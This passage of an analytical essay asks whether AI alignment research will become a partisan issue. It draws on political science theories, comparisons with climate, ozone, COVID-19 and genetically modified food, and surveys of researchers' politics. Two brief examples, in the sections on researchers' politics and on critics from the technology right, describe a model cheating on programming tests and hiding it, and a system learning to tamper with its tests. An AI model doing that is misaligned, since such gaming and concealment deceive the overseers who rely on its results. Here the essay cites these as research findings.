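| B opposes it, and 40% of opponents would switch but only 10% of supporters | 49 | 51 |
| B opposes it, and donors' advertisements win B another 3 voters | 49 | 51 |

Activists can keep B from supporting regulation without changing the general election. If they control B's primaries, a candidate who supports regulation may never become the nominee, so a likely loss of 2 voters in November will not change that candidate's decision.

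The obstacle may not last, because voters learn from party cues. Suppose B at first opposes regulation only to please a donor, and its voters then come to agree with their leaders. Once support among B's voters has fallen from 30 to 10, supporters and opponents are equally numerous across the electorate, and opposing regulation no longer puts B at an electoral disadvantage. Even if the donor then left, the parties would have no electoral reason to agree again.

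### Groups that set party positions

On a rival account, organized groups choose party positions and politicians then persuade voters to support them. In *Party Position Change in American Politics* (2009), David Karol treated parties as coalitions of groups that politicians have to keep together. He described three ways a party changes its position. A group already in the coalition may change its mind, as labor unions did when they turned against free trade and Democrats followed. A party may take in a new group along with its demands, as both parties did on abortion. Or, if no organized group in the coalition cares much, politicians may change position to attract voters in general, as they have on military spending. Karol expected positions changed in this last way to be the least stable.

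If he is right, the parties' positions on AI safety could keep changing until one of them takes in a group with strong views on it, such as a union worried about jobs or investors opposed to regulation. Competition for votes would still matter, but mainly while no such group constrained the parties.

*A Theory of Political Parties* (2012), by Kathleen Bawn and colleagues including Karol, Noel and Zaller, goes further. It argues that groups with intense demands create parties to control the government. In this account, the groups agree on a nominee who will serve all of them, and most voters pay too little attention to notice how far the nominee's positions are from their own. In the invented election, if only half of the voters who might switch knew where the parties stood, B would lose 1 voter instead of 2 by opposing regulation. But groups do not always control nominations. Trump won the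 2016 Republican nomination without early support from most of the party's leading officials.

Race fits this account too. Eric Schickler argued in *Racial Realignment* (2016) that unions, Black voters and civil rights activists had moved northern Democrats toward civil rights by the 1940s, long before the presidential candidates divided on the issue in 1964. On his evidence, the change began among groups and state parties, and national leaders joined it late.

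Technology policy under President Biden offers a more recent but imperfect example. Saunders discusses an August 2024 poll that asked voters what the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, should focus on. Data security got 87% support as a priority, while the agency's lawsuit to stop Meta from buying a virtual-reality fitness company got only 24%. Democratic regulators had pursued such lawsuits with the backing of a well-organized antitrust movement, as Bawn and colleagues would expect. But a Democratic firm ran the poll for a client, and a group with corporate technology partners used it to argue for a friendlier technology policy. Voters who did not consider the lawsuit a priority also did not necessarily oppose it.

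Economic interests might divide the parties even without pressure from organized groups. *AI politics polarization and chaos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that AI will hurt students and professionals, who lean left, and benefit business owners and manual workers, whom it places on the right. It predicts that alignment research will therefore become as controversial as climate science. Politicians would then be responding to an existing division instead of creating one. But the prediction depends on which jobs AI replaces and on whether voters connect alignment research with their own wages.

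*How new issues become polarized*, a study of American state legislatures, likewise lists participation by interested groups as one of several possible triggers of partisanship.

### Presidents

A president can also give the other party a reason to oppose something popular. In *Beyond Ideology* (2009), the political scientist Frances Lee found that Democrats and Republicans in the Senate often fought over the many issues that had little to do with ideology, as well as over the proper role of government. Lee attributes much of this conflict to competition for power, since senators can damage the other party's reputation by how they treat its proposals, even on matters with broad support.

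Presidential involvement made the conflict worse. *Dividers, not uniters*, Lee's article on Senate votes from 1981 to 2004, explains that a president's success tends to help everyone in the president's party, because the president is its most visible leader, while members of the other party benefit little and may suffer for it. According to *The Polarizing Force of Presidential Leadership* (2013), a commentary that draws on her work, a president who takes a public position makes a party-line vote much more likely, even on an uncontroversial subject.

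In the invented election, suppose A's president proposes the regulation, and passing it would make 3 of B's voters switch to A out of gratitude. If B cooperates, the parties' positions match but the president gets the credit, and A leads 53 to 47. If B opposes the law and blocks it, A leads by only 52 to 48, so blocking a popular law is now B's better option. If B opposes the law and fails to block it, B loses voters both for its opposition and because the president gets the credit, and it trails 55 to 45. The incentive to oppose is therefore strongest where the minority can stop a bill, as it often can in the Senate.

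Presidents might choose subjects that already divide the parties, which would make their involvement look more divisive than it is. Lee addresses this possibility in an appendix to her book, but it is hard to rule out completely because nobody can assign issues to presidents at random. *Delayed Gratification*, a study of House votes between 1971 and 2010, also found wider party divisions on presidents' priorities. It attributes them to competition for the White House, regardless of what is on the president's agenda.

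A shift of 2 voters in 100 is worth fighting over only if it might change who governs. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Frances E. Lee Is Dissecting American Politics*, Lee says that before 1980 both parties regarded the Democrats as the natural majority in Congress, so Republicans had more reason to cooperate. Now either party could win control at the next election, so both put more effort into messages and votes that make the other look bad.

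### Bills that nobody notices

The "Secret Congress" argument complements Lee's finding. Matthew Yglesias and Simon Bazelon coined the name in a 2021 essay, where they argued that Congress passes a good deal of bipartisan legislation on subjects that get little publicity. In December 2020, for example, Congress used a large spending bill to order a reduction in hydrofluorocarbons, a group of strong greenhouse gases, and President Trump signed it, even though climate policy was already among the most partisan subjects in the country.

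The invented election shows how obscurity could help a bill pass. If voters do not hear about the bill, nobody switches parties over it and the president gets no credit for passing it, so legislators can bargain over its contents. This fits Lee's research on how majorities succeed, as the Niskanen Center's *2021 will feature closely divided Congress and a new president* describes it. Majority parties achieve about half of their agenda, almost always by dropping the most controversial parts or looking for uncontroversial compromises. When they fail, divisions within the party are as likely to be responsible as the opposition.

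It is harder to show that obscurity causes agreement. Journalists report conflict, so a bill that everyone accepts may be obscure because it is uncontroversial. Keeping a president out of the way is also not always enough to pass a bill. In 2013 eight senators from both parties, not President Obama, led an effort to reform immigration law. *The Polarizing Force of Presidential Leadership* presents this as one reason for the bill's broad support. The bill passed the Senate 68 to 32, but the House never voted on it.

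Organized groups can also influence issues that get little public attention. If Bawn and colleagues are right that these groups do best when voters are not paying attention, a little-known bill on AI testing might avoid a party fight but leave AI companies with more influence over its contents.

### Does AI offer a route to power?

The broadest evidence comes from *Meeting the Coming Wave*, for which Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to identify speeches about AI and work and classify what each speaker said, and checked its decisions against those of human coders. Speeches on the subject rose from about 0.2% of the total in 2023 to nearly 0.6% in early 2026. Although this growth was rapid, politicians would probably have talked about AI and jobs more if they had seen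 the subject as an easy way to win votes.

Chueri and Törnberg found that radical-right parties talked about AI much as the mainstream right did. If challengers gain most from new issues, radical-right parties seem well placed to benefit from this one, because workers whose jobs are vulnerable to automation are more likely to support them and they already accuse established parties of betraying ordinary people. But among speeches with a clear view of AI's effect on work, radical-right parties, liberals and Christian democrats mentioned opportunities in roughly 80% to 86%. About nine in ten such speeches by the radical left described a threat, although radical-left parties did not talk about the subject more than others and may have talked about it slightly less.

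Chueri and Törnberg also found that, after allowing for party family, country and year, governing parties leaned toward opportunity and investment, while opposition parties leaned toward threat and regulation. This suggests that a party's position depends partly on whether it holds power. But if parties wanted regulation mainly for the offices it creates, governing parties should favor it more, since they would control those offices. Governing parties may value growth more because they will be blamed for a weak economy.

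Surveys suggest that voters disagree about AI in ways politicians could use. In a *Public Opinion Quarterly* study, Borwein et al. asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians whom AI would help and whom it would harm. A significant share expected it to harm consumers and to replace workers' skills instead of complementing them. These beliefs predicted support for policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt, and they divided voters along existing party lines. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers sorted people into four groups by belief and concluded that politicians could easily exploit the divisions between them.

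That conclusion is a prediction, because a survey of beliefs cannot show what happens when a politician tries to use them. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly with an experiment in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. In October and November 2024, they recruited 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement on AI and automation from an invented politician, and a control group read none. The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene and whether participants would sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

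In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The optimistic statement reduced willingness to sign by 3 percentage points and the balanced one by 3.5 points. Among people still willing to sign, both statements raised the share who chose the balanced petition, rather than driving people toward opposite extremes. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians have good reason to hesitate before making AI a central issue.

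The results for the pessimistic statement are less discouraging for a politician who wants to campaign against AI. The statement raised demand for government intervention by 6.7 points and mentions of job losses by 12.1 points, so such a politician would have persuaded people, but it had no clear effect on their willingness to sign. These effects may not last, since a follow-up about two months later found no remaining influence on policy preferences.

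The setting also differed from a campaign because the invented politician had no party or opponent. Only about 3% of participants went on to sign a petition on the website. A real political fight might mobilize people in ways that one calm statement cannot, so the 2026 midterms are a better test. But Battiston and colleagues, whose discussion paper has not been peer reviewed, also cite earlier evidence that people support promises to protect workers less when the threat is AI than when it is offshoring.

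Money may also be keeping politicians quiet. Leicht writes in *the flood* that the AI industry's conspicuous spending has led candidates to avoid commenting on AI altogether. Patheos also describes most Democratic politicians as silent on AI and points to both parties' reliance on campaign money. If donors only made parties avoid AI, they would prevent division as well as debate, so for the parties to split, donors would have to hold one back more than the other.

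Alignment research itself offers few votes. The beliefs in these surveys are about jobs and prices, and few people seem likely to change party over research into how a model behaves, so a party would gain little by taking the opposite side. Alignment research is more likely to become partisan as part of a larger political conflict. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht expects AI politics to be "about politics, not AI", absorbed into whatever grievances already dominate. For example, a senator who wants to deny a president a victory could vote against a bill that funds alignment research without objecting to the research.

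## Why did climate change divide the parties when ozone protection did not?

Global warming, damage to the ozone layer, COVID-19 and genetically modified food all entered American politics as technical subjects on which Republican and Democratic voters barely differed. Global warming later divided the parties, and of the other three, only COVID-19 did so to a comparable degree. Comparing the four can rule out some simple explanations for why a scientific issue becomes partisan, but it cannot prove the cause.

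### A gap that took a decade to open

For much of the twentieth century, both parties claimed credit for protecting nature. Dunlap notes in *Climate-Change Views* that Republican president Richard Nixon worked with a Democratic Congress on several of the country's most important environmental laws.

The polling company Gallup has asked Americans since 1997 whether the effects of global warming have already begun. The figures below for 1997 and 2008 come from Gallup (2008), those for 2001 and 2010 from McCright and Dunlap (2011), in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views*, those for 2016 from Pacific Standard's *Climate Change Is Becoming a More Polarizing Topic*, and the latest from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

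| Year | Democrats who say the effects have begun | Republicans who say so | Partisan gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 46% | 47% | −1 |
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| 2008 | 76% | 41% | 35 |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 |
| 2016 | 75% | 41% | 34 |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 |

Each of the polls from 2001 to 2010 covered only about 1,000 people, so a change of a few points from one year to the next means little, but the long trend is far too large to be sampling error. Democrats have moved 36 points since 1997, and Republicans have moved 19 points the other way. But Republicans moved further than Democrats on the cause of warming. In 2001, majorities of both parties blamed human activity, with 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans doing so. By 2026, 90% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans did.

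Gallup interviews different people each year, so these figures cannot show how many Republicans changed their minds and how many people who worried about the climate stopped calling themselves Republicans.

The parties still agree on some things. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026) reports that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans think the federal government is doing too little, but 54% of Republicans support taking part in international efforts. Among Republicans, 48% of those under 30 say the government is doing too little, compared with 21% of those 50 and over.

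### Who turned Republicans against climate science?

McCright and Dunlap's explanation starts with organized opposition. In the early 1990s conservative foundations and think tanks, some with money from oil and coal companies, feared that the evidence for climate change would justify regulation, so they began to promote a small number of scientists who disputed it. Journalists who wanted to present both sides gave these scientists far more attention than their standing in the field warranted. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, their leaders began attacking the evidence too, and George W. Bush's administration later did the same. Voters then learned about the issue from politicians and news outlets they trusted.

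The Gallup data fit the last step. From 2001 to 2010, 79% of Democrats with a college degree said that warming had begun, against 59% of those without one. Among Republicans, the figures were 45% and 40%. Of Republicans who said they understood the issue very well, 37% believed that warming had begun, against 44% of other Republicans. The parties were furthest apart among educated people, where the division should have been smallest if ignorance had caused it. Zaller's model predicts this pattern if educated people follow politics more closely. But McCright and Dunlap did not measure which messages people had heard, so the surveys cannot show that the think tanks were responsible.

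*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) measured political messages in news coverage and puts more weight on those from Democrats. It combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a record of climate skepticism from 1986 to 2014 and compared that record with a software analysis of news coverage. Skepticism, including among Republicans, changed along with cues from politicians, especially Democrats. The paper also tested party cues in an experiment with 3,000 Americans, and it concludes that Republicans were reacting against Democrats.

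An essay in *Debate*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research organization, argues that Republicans mostly heard about the dangers of climate change from people whose politics they disliked. Al Gore, for example, was the Democratic vice president and presidential candidate before he became the best-known campaigner on the subject. The essay also argues that there is "relatively little evidence" that the climate misinformation campaign reached the public directly in a way that mattered.

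Both accounts are compatible with the word "directly". Think tanks could have persuaded Republican politicians without reaching many voters, and if the party had supported climate policy, its voters would have had less reason to see it as a Democratic cause. Timing also makes the accounts hard to separate, because Democrats talk about the climate most when they are proposing laws, which is also when industry and Republicans campaign hardest against them. The experiment avoids that problem, but one message in an online survey is a poor substitute for twenty years of news.

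Republicans also had some leaders who took the other position, including John McCain, who supported limits on emissions. Axios (2018) quotes Anthony Leiserowitz of Yale as saying that Republican belief in climate change peaked during McCain's 2008 presidential campaign and had dropped by 14% two years later. In Gallup's series, Republican belief was slightly higher in 2007 than in March 2008, when McCain secured the nomination, so his campaign may not have raised it. But both series show a steep fall after he lost and Barack Obama, a Democrat, took office. The recession may have contributed, since people tend to worry less about the environment when they fear for their jobs.

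A comparison with evolution suggests that politicians had an unusually large influence on opinion about climate change. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of climate skepticism among conservatives but had no influence on their doubts about evolution. A scientific issue can therefore divide left from right without much help from politicians, as evolution did, presumably through religion.

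### Ozone and the Montreal Protocol

The ozone problem resembled climate change in that the danger was invisible and global, and the chemical industry disputed the science for years. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

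Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required industrial countries to cut CFC use to half of 1986 levels by the end of the century, gave developing countries more time, and restricted trade with countries that did not join. Governments later tightened it into a near-total ban.

President Reagan, a Republican who had campaigned against regulation, supported the Montreal Protocol. Some of his officials did not, and newspapers reported that his interior secretary, Donald Hodel, preferred encouraging people to wear hats and sunglasses. Reagan sided with the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency, and the Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0 in March 1988. Frances Lee found that a president's support for a policy usually increases conflict between the parties, but here Reagan's support reduced it. Most Democrats already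 wanted controls on CFCs, so opposing Reagan would have meant opposing their own policy, and Republicans had no reason to see the treaty as a Democratic project.

The industry was also small. Five American companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, produced about a quarter of the world's supply but earned only about 2% of its revenue from them. In 1986 the industry's lobbying group dropped its opposition to international limits. American companies had already lost most of the spray-can market to a domestic ban in 1978, so a treaty would put their foreign competitors under similar rules. They also knew of chemicals that could replace CFCs in many uses, though not all were ready for sale in 1987. Few customers would buy these more expensive substitutes while CFCs remained legal, so regulation gave the companies a market for them.

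In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared cost-benefit estimates for the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, with those for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement to limit greenhouse gases. One estimate put the Montreal Protocol's benefits to the United States at about $3.6 trillion and its costs at $21 billion. An estimate for Kyoto put the benefits at $12 billion and the costs at $325 billion. The Kyoto figures depend heavily on how economists value harm to future generations, and they count only benefits to Americans. Still, given such estimates, a politician who cared only about the national interest could support the Montreal Protocol and reject Kyoto.

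Cost is a better explanation for the United States never ratifying the Kyoto Protocol than for the split between the parties. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The expected cost had united the parties against such a treaty. They divided later, as Democratic leaders kept pressing for action on climate change and most Republican leaders came to reject it.

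In 1995 two Republican representatives, Tom DeLay and John Doolittle, introduced bills to repeal or delay the American phase-out of CFCs. They questioned the science of ozone depletion much as other Republicans were questioning climate science. The bills failed. By then, chemical companies had invested heavily in substitutes and did not want CFCs to return.

Senate voting on the Montreal Protocol became more partisan when the treaty was extended from ozone to climate change. In 2022 the Senate voted on the Kigali Amendment, which added hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases that do not destroy ozone and that Congress had already voted to reduce in 2020. American manufacturers supported the amendment, as they had supported the original treaty, and the Senate approved it 69 to 27. All 27 opponents were Republicans, although 21 Republicans voted in favor. The connection to climate change may have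 cost the amendment Republican votes, but the Senate was also far more partisan in 2022 than in 1988, when it approved the original treaty.

### COVID-19

In *Elusive Consensus*, Green and colleagues (2020) studied about 31,000 tweets about COVID-19 that members of Congress sent between the first confirmed US case in January 2020 and the end of March. They trained a computer program to guess a politician's party from the text and date of a tweet, and treated accurate guesses as a sign of polarization. Accuracy peaked in mid-February, before most Americans had changed their daily lives. Democrats wrote about the disease more often and stressed public health and workers, while Republicans wrote more about China and businesses.

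This measure detects differences in emphasis, which can exist without disagreement. A senator who blames China for the virus may still want people to stay at home. In late March, when the parties were already talking about the emergency in different ways, the Senate passed a relief package of about $2 trillion by 96 to 0.

Voters soon behaved differently too. Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky surveyed 3,000 Americans between March 20 and 23, and found that Republicans were less likely than Democrats to report precautions such as washing their hands more often and avoiding gatherings. Party predicted people's behavior and attitudes more consistently than anything else the researchers measured. Democrats were more likely to live in the large cities that the virus reached first, which could explain some of the gap, but the gap remained after the researchers accounted for differences between places.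 In early June, 76% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans told Pew that they had worn a mask in stores all or most of the time in the past month. By August, the gap had narrowed to 92% and 76%, as masks became normal and many places required them.

Canadian politicians behaved differently from American ones, though the virus and the advice were much the same in both countries. Merkley and several colleagues found no members of parliament who played down the danger in the early months, and supporters of different parties practised social distancing at similar rates. Canada differs from the United States in many ways, but this is good evidence that the disease alone did not determine who took it seriously.

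Leaders could not always undo a division once it existed. Trump's administration funded the rapid development of Covid vaccines, and Trump wanted credit for them, but Republicans became much less likely than Democrats to get vaccinated. When he recommended the vaccines at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, some of the crowd booed. The pandemic also seems to have had a lasting effect on trust in science. The Los Angeles Times' *The Earth keeps getting hotter* (2026) reports that about 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in October 2025, a much wider gap than before the pandemic.

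### Genetically modified food

Public worry about a technology does not always divide the parties. In a 2014 Pew survey, 37% of American adults said genetically modified food was generally safe to eat, compared with 88% of the scientists Pew surveyed. Two years later, 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats told Pew that such food was worse for health than other food.

Party leaders had given voters little reason to divide. The Reagan administration set up the framework for regulating biotechnology in 1986, and later presidents of both parties kept it. Farmers and seed companies had supporters in both parties. Opponents of the technology included left-wing critics of large corporations as well as people who wanted natural food for religious or health reasons. People also cared much less about the subject than their answers about safety might suggest, with only 16% telling Pew in 2016 that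 they cared about it a great deal.

Congress did fight over labels for genetically modified food. Vermont required them from July 2016, and food companies asked Congress to stop states from writing their own rules. Congress responded with a law that replaced Vermont's requirement with a weaker national one. It passed the Senate 63 to 30 and the House 306 to 117, with Democrats on both sides, and President Obama signed it. Lawmakers disagreed more than voters did, but the dispute did not turn the food itself into a partisan issue.

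### Which differences matter?

The two cases differ in who spoke first, who paid, what governments proposed to do, how much attention the issue received, and whether the affected industry had ties to one party.

| | Climate change | Ozone | COVID-19 | Genetically modified food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prominent voices | Scientists, then mainly Democrats | Scientists, then officials of both parties | Health officials, then party leaders with different messages | Companies and campaigners, with few party leaders |
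| Who bore the cost | Energy companies and most consumers | A few producers and their customers | Almost everyone, immediately | Mainly food and seed companies |
| Proposed role of the state | Large and lasting | Strict but narrow | Very large but temporary | Safety rules and labels |
| Salience | Low for long periods, then high | High for a short time | Extremely high | Low |
| Industry tied to one party | Yes, fossil fuels to Republicans | No | No single industry | Only loosely |

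Scientists warned about both ozone depletion and climate change, so a scientific warning does not by itself make an issue partisan. Neither does public concern, since concern about genetically modified food has not divided the parties. Industry opposition is not enough either, because CFC producers resisted controls for about a decade without turning Republicans as a party against those controls. An industry with ties to one party probably helped to divide Americans over climate change, but COVID-19 divided them without one, so such an industry is not necessary.

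Public attention does not neatly explain why climate change divided the parties and ozone protection did not. The ozone hole was major news in the late 1980s. Climate change barely came up in the 2000 presidential campaign, according to McCright and Dunlap, yet by March 2001 the parties were already 11 points apart on it.

On climate change and COVID-19, unlike the other two issues, party leaders sent conflicting messages and the proposed measures would have changed how most people live or work. The first feature fits the research on party cues, and the second fits Campbell and Kay's experiments on solution aversion. Because each case has both features or neither, the comparison cannot show which matters more, or whether such measures lead politicians to disagree. Canada's experience with COVID-19 suggests that broad restrictions are not enough to divide the parties without conflicting messages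 from leaders, at least at first.

Four cases are too few for a stronger conclusion. Five yes-or-no factors can combine in 32 ways, so many theories would fit these four cases equally well. The cases are also well known because of how they turned out. A random sample of scientific issues would include many that never reached Congress, and might show that conflict between party leaders is rarer, or less important, than it seems here.

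The period matters as well. Antonio and Brulle (2011), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Politics*, link the climate split to a broader polarization of American politics. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change*, compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found similar partisan patterns in concern about other environmental problems. The climate split may therefore be partly due to the decades in which climate change became prominent, rather than to the issue itself. If scientists had discovered the ozone hole in 2015, the Senate might not have voted 83 to 0. Genetically modified food is some evidence against this explanation, since it stayed nonpartisan among voters well into the 2010s.

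### What AI has in common with each

Like climate change, AI involves warnings about future harm and proposals to regulate a rich industry whose products much of the economy uses. But climate scientists agree on the main facts far more than AI researchers agree about the chance of a catastrophe, so politicians can doubt the danger from AI without rejecting a scientific consensus.

A few companies make the most advanced AI systems, just as a few made CFCs, which makes rules easier to enforce. But no known substitute offers the benefits of powerful AI without the risks. Successful alignment research would come closest, because companies could keep selling AI while making it safer. CFC producers could tell when a substitute worked, whereas researchers do not yet have a reliable way to show that a very capable AI system will behave as intended.

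The facts about AI, like those about COVID-19, change quickly, which leaves voters dependent on whoever explains them first. AI could also affect most people's jobs within a few years. The type of policy matters too. During the pandemic, senators voted unanimously for relief money while the parties were dividing over precautions. Funding alignment research requires much less of the public than restricting daily life or limiting AI companies.

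Like genetically modified food, AI is a product that large companies are introducing to an uneasy public, and both have led to disputes over whether federal law should override state rules. Most people could ignore the food debate because modified ingredients rarely changed what they ate or paid. AI is harder to ignore for someone whose employer has started using it, although that person may still have no opinion about alignment research.

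## Are alignment researchers and their methods on one side of politics?

Alignment research could become associated with one side of politics if voters saw its researchers as partisans, or its methods as a way to put one party's opinions into chatbots. Most of the researchers are left of center. It is harder to tell whether their methods favor the left, because the answer depends on how one tests a model.

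### The researchers' own politics

The best evidence comes from AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research. In spring 2024 it surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists who do not do technical alignment work. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, has supplied AI safety with much of its money and many of its recruits. According to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, about 55% of the researchers identified as politically progressive to some extent, compared with about 80% of the effective altruists. Only four researchers and two effective altruists identified as conservative.

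Roughly four in ten researchers therefore chose neither description. The researchers and the effective altruists both cared little about tradition, but the researchers tended to value liberty, while the effective altruists tended not to and cared more about compassion.

AE Studio found nearly all its respondents by posting on two online forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and offering to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. Academics and company engineers who don't read those forums had little chance to take part. Even if the 125 researchers had been a random sample, the margin of error on the 55% would be about nine points. Another reason for caution is that AE Studio reported that effective altruists thought AI risk a less promising cause than animal welfare, whereas a commenter on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* had found the reverse in much larger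 surveys of the movement.

On politics, though, other surveys have had similar results. In the effective altruism movement's own 2024 survey, which 2,078 people answered, 70% placed themselves on the left or center-left, 11.9% in the center and 4.5% on the right, while 7.3% called themselves libertarian. In surveys of readers of LessWrong, where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, most have described themselves as liberals, social democrats or libertarians, and very few as conservatives.

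Alignment researchers' politics seem fairly typical of similar professions. *Homogenous* (2018), Mitchell Langbert's study of voter registration at leading American liberal arts colleges, found about six Democrats for every Republican among computer scientists. The comparison is inexact because party registration is a different measure from a self-chosen label, and many alignment researchers live outside the United States. But the field recruits young, highly educated people in a few large cities, and such people tend to lean left whatever they work on.

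There seems to be no good data on researchers' political donations, and donations by the field's rich backers are a poor substitute. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose foundation has long been one of the largest funders of AI safety, pledged $20 million with his wife to help defeat Trump in 2016. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud, publicly gave mainly to Democrats but claimed to have secretly given about as much to Republicans. Elon Musk, who funded some of the first AI safety research grants in 2015, spent more than $250 million helping Trump and other Republicans in 2024.

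A left-of-center membership does not make the work left-wing. If a researcher finds that a model cheats on programming tests and hides it, a colleague with different politics can run the same tests and should get the same result. Politics could still affect which problems researchers choose and what they count as harm. A team with no conservatives, for example, may not notice that a chatbot lectures conservative users. AE Studio warns that the shortage of conservatives could cause problems like those in universities, especially as more of the field turns to advocacy.

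### Critics on the left

Some of the field's harshest critics work in AI ethics. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work, to a family of overlapping ideologies. TESCREAL stands for seven of them, including effective altruism and transhumanism, which advocates enhancing humans with technology. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies descend from twentieth-century eugenics and keep some of its discriminatory attitudes. In their view, wealthy backers use the language of safety to avoid accountability while building systems that concentrate power and harm marginalized people.

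Parts of this history are well documented. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was a president of Britain's Eugenics Society, and a few very rich people have paid for much AI safety work. But an idea's origins do not show whether a test for deception works, and many people who study such tests have no interest in transhumanism. The bundle also includes both people who want to build AGI quickly and people who want to stop it. Roughly two-thirds of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems for defined tasks instead of AGI, and some of the researchers they criticize would agree.

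Gebru and others have also argued that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. When an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, she and three co-authors replied that it ignored the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power already under way. They wanted laws forcing companies to disclose how they build their systems. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), with experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. That answers the objection as it applies to public concern, but the two causes may still compete for grants and legislators' time, which are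 more limited.

### Critics on the technology right

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen compared advocates of AI regulation to the supporters of Prohibition, who included sincere "Baptists" and "bootleggers" who stood to profit from a ban on legal alcohol. He counted people who fear that AI will destroy humanity as Baptists, and executives who want rules to keep out competitors as bootleggers. He also argued that a machine cannot decide to kill anyone because it has no motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, similarly accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would suit it.

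Alignment researchers do not need to assume that a machine has human motives. For example, if training rewards a system for high test scores, the system may learn to tamper with the test, and researchers can check whether it does. Self-interest is a more plausible motive when a company asks for a licensing law than when a university team publishes a free method for detecting deception, though a warning can be correct even if whoever gives it stands to gain.

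Other critics on the right fear the state more than the companies. In lectures in 2025, the investor Peter Thiel argued that fear of catastrophe, including one caused by AI, could persuade people to accept a tyrannical world government. His concern has some basis in the field's own literature. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether dangerous technologies might make pervasive surveillance and strong global governance necessary. But successful alignment research would weaken the case for such measures, because governments would have less reason to restrict systems that people could trust.

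Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the names of a single campaign against technology. This groups AI safety with AI ethics, although many in AI ethics regard AI safety as a product of Silicon Valley's ideology. Left-wing critics say AI safety serves billionaires, and critics on the technology right say it serves regulators, so hostility to it does not by itself show which party someone supports.

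### Conservative cases for alignment

AE Studio published *Making a conservative case for alignment* after Trump won the 2024 election. The essay argues that conservatives want to preserve institutions and achievements that took generations to build, and that all of these would be lost if AI displaced humanity. It also argues that an AI system outside anyone's control would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese AI system would. It calls for large public investment in research and opposes restrictive regulation.

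This case depends heavily on what researchers call the alignment tax, the performance or money that a company gives up to make a system safer. *Making a conservative case for alignment* expresses hope for a negative tax, meaning techniques that make systems more capable as well as safer. If researchers find such techniques, a government that wants to win a race with China has good reason to fund them. If safety requires delay, a conservative persuaded by this argument may be unwilling to accept the delay. AE Studio also has a stake in the proposal because, as the essay acknowledges, its own work is among the neglected kinds of research it wants the government to fund.

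*A Conservative Vision for AI Alignment*, an essay posted on LessWrong, objects to the hope that AI could find and satisfy the values people would agree on if they thought for long enough. The best-known version of this hope is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had grown up further together. The essay argues that conflict between values helps give life meaning, and that an AI that removed these conflicts would leave people with nothing important to settle for themselves. It proposes that AI instead help communities maintain their norms and work through their disputes.

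Readers raised two main objections. The first was that Yudkowsky's proposal does not require everyone to agree, since the AI is supposed to act only where people's considered wishes coincide. The second was that communities that reject powerful AI to keep their customs may lose out economically to those that adopt it. One of the essay's two authors replied that the essay describes an aim but does not yet offer a plan for achieving it.

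At least one prominent alignment researcher is on the Trumpist right. Richard Ngo, who previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has described himself as right-wing in the MAGA sense as well as the libertarian one. In a talk to effective altruists in Boston, he argued that the well-meaning environmental movement had made climate change worse by blocking nuclear power. He warned that AI safety could do similar damage by burdening developers with bureaucracy, obstructing open-source models that researchers need, or concentrating control over AI in a few hands.

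Ngo's critics in the movement objected to several of his factual claims and to the way he mixed a political argument into a talk about strategy. He conceded that he had overstated the point about climate change and marked one of his charts as incorrect. His worries about centralized power also appear in left-wing criticism of AI companies, and someone can share them while rejecting the rest of his politics.

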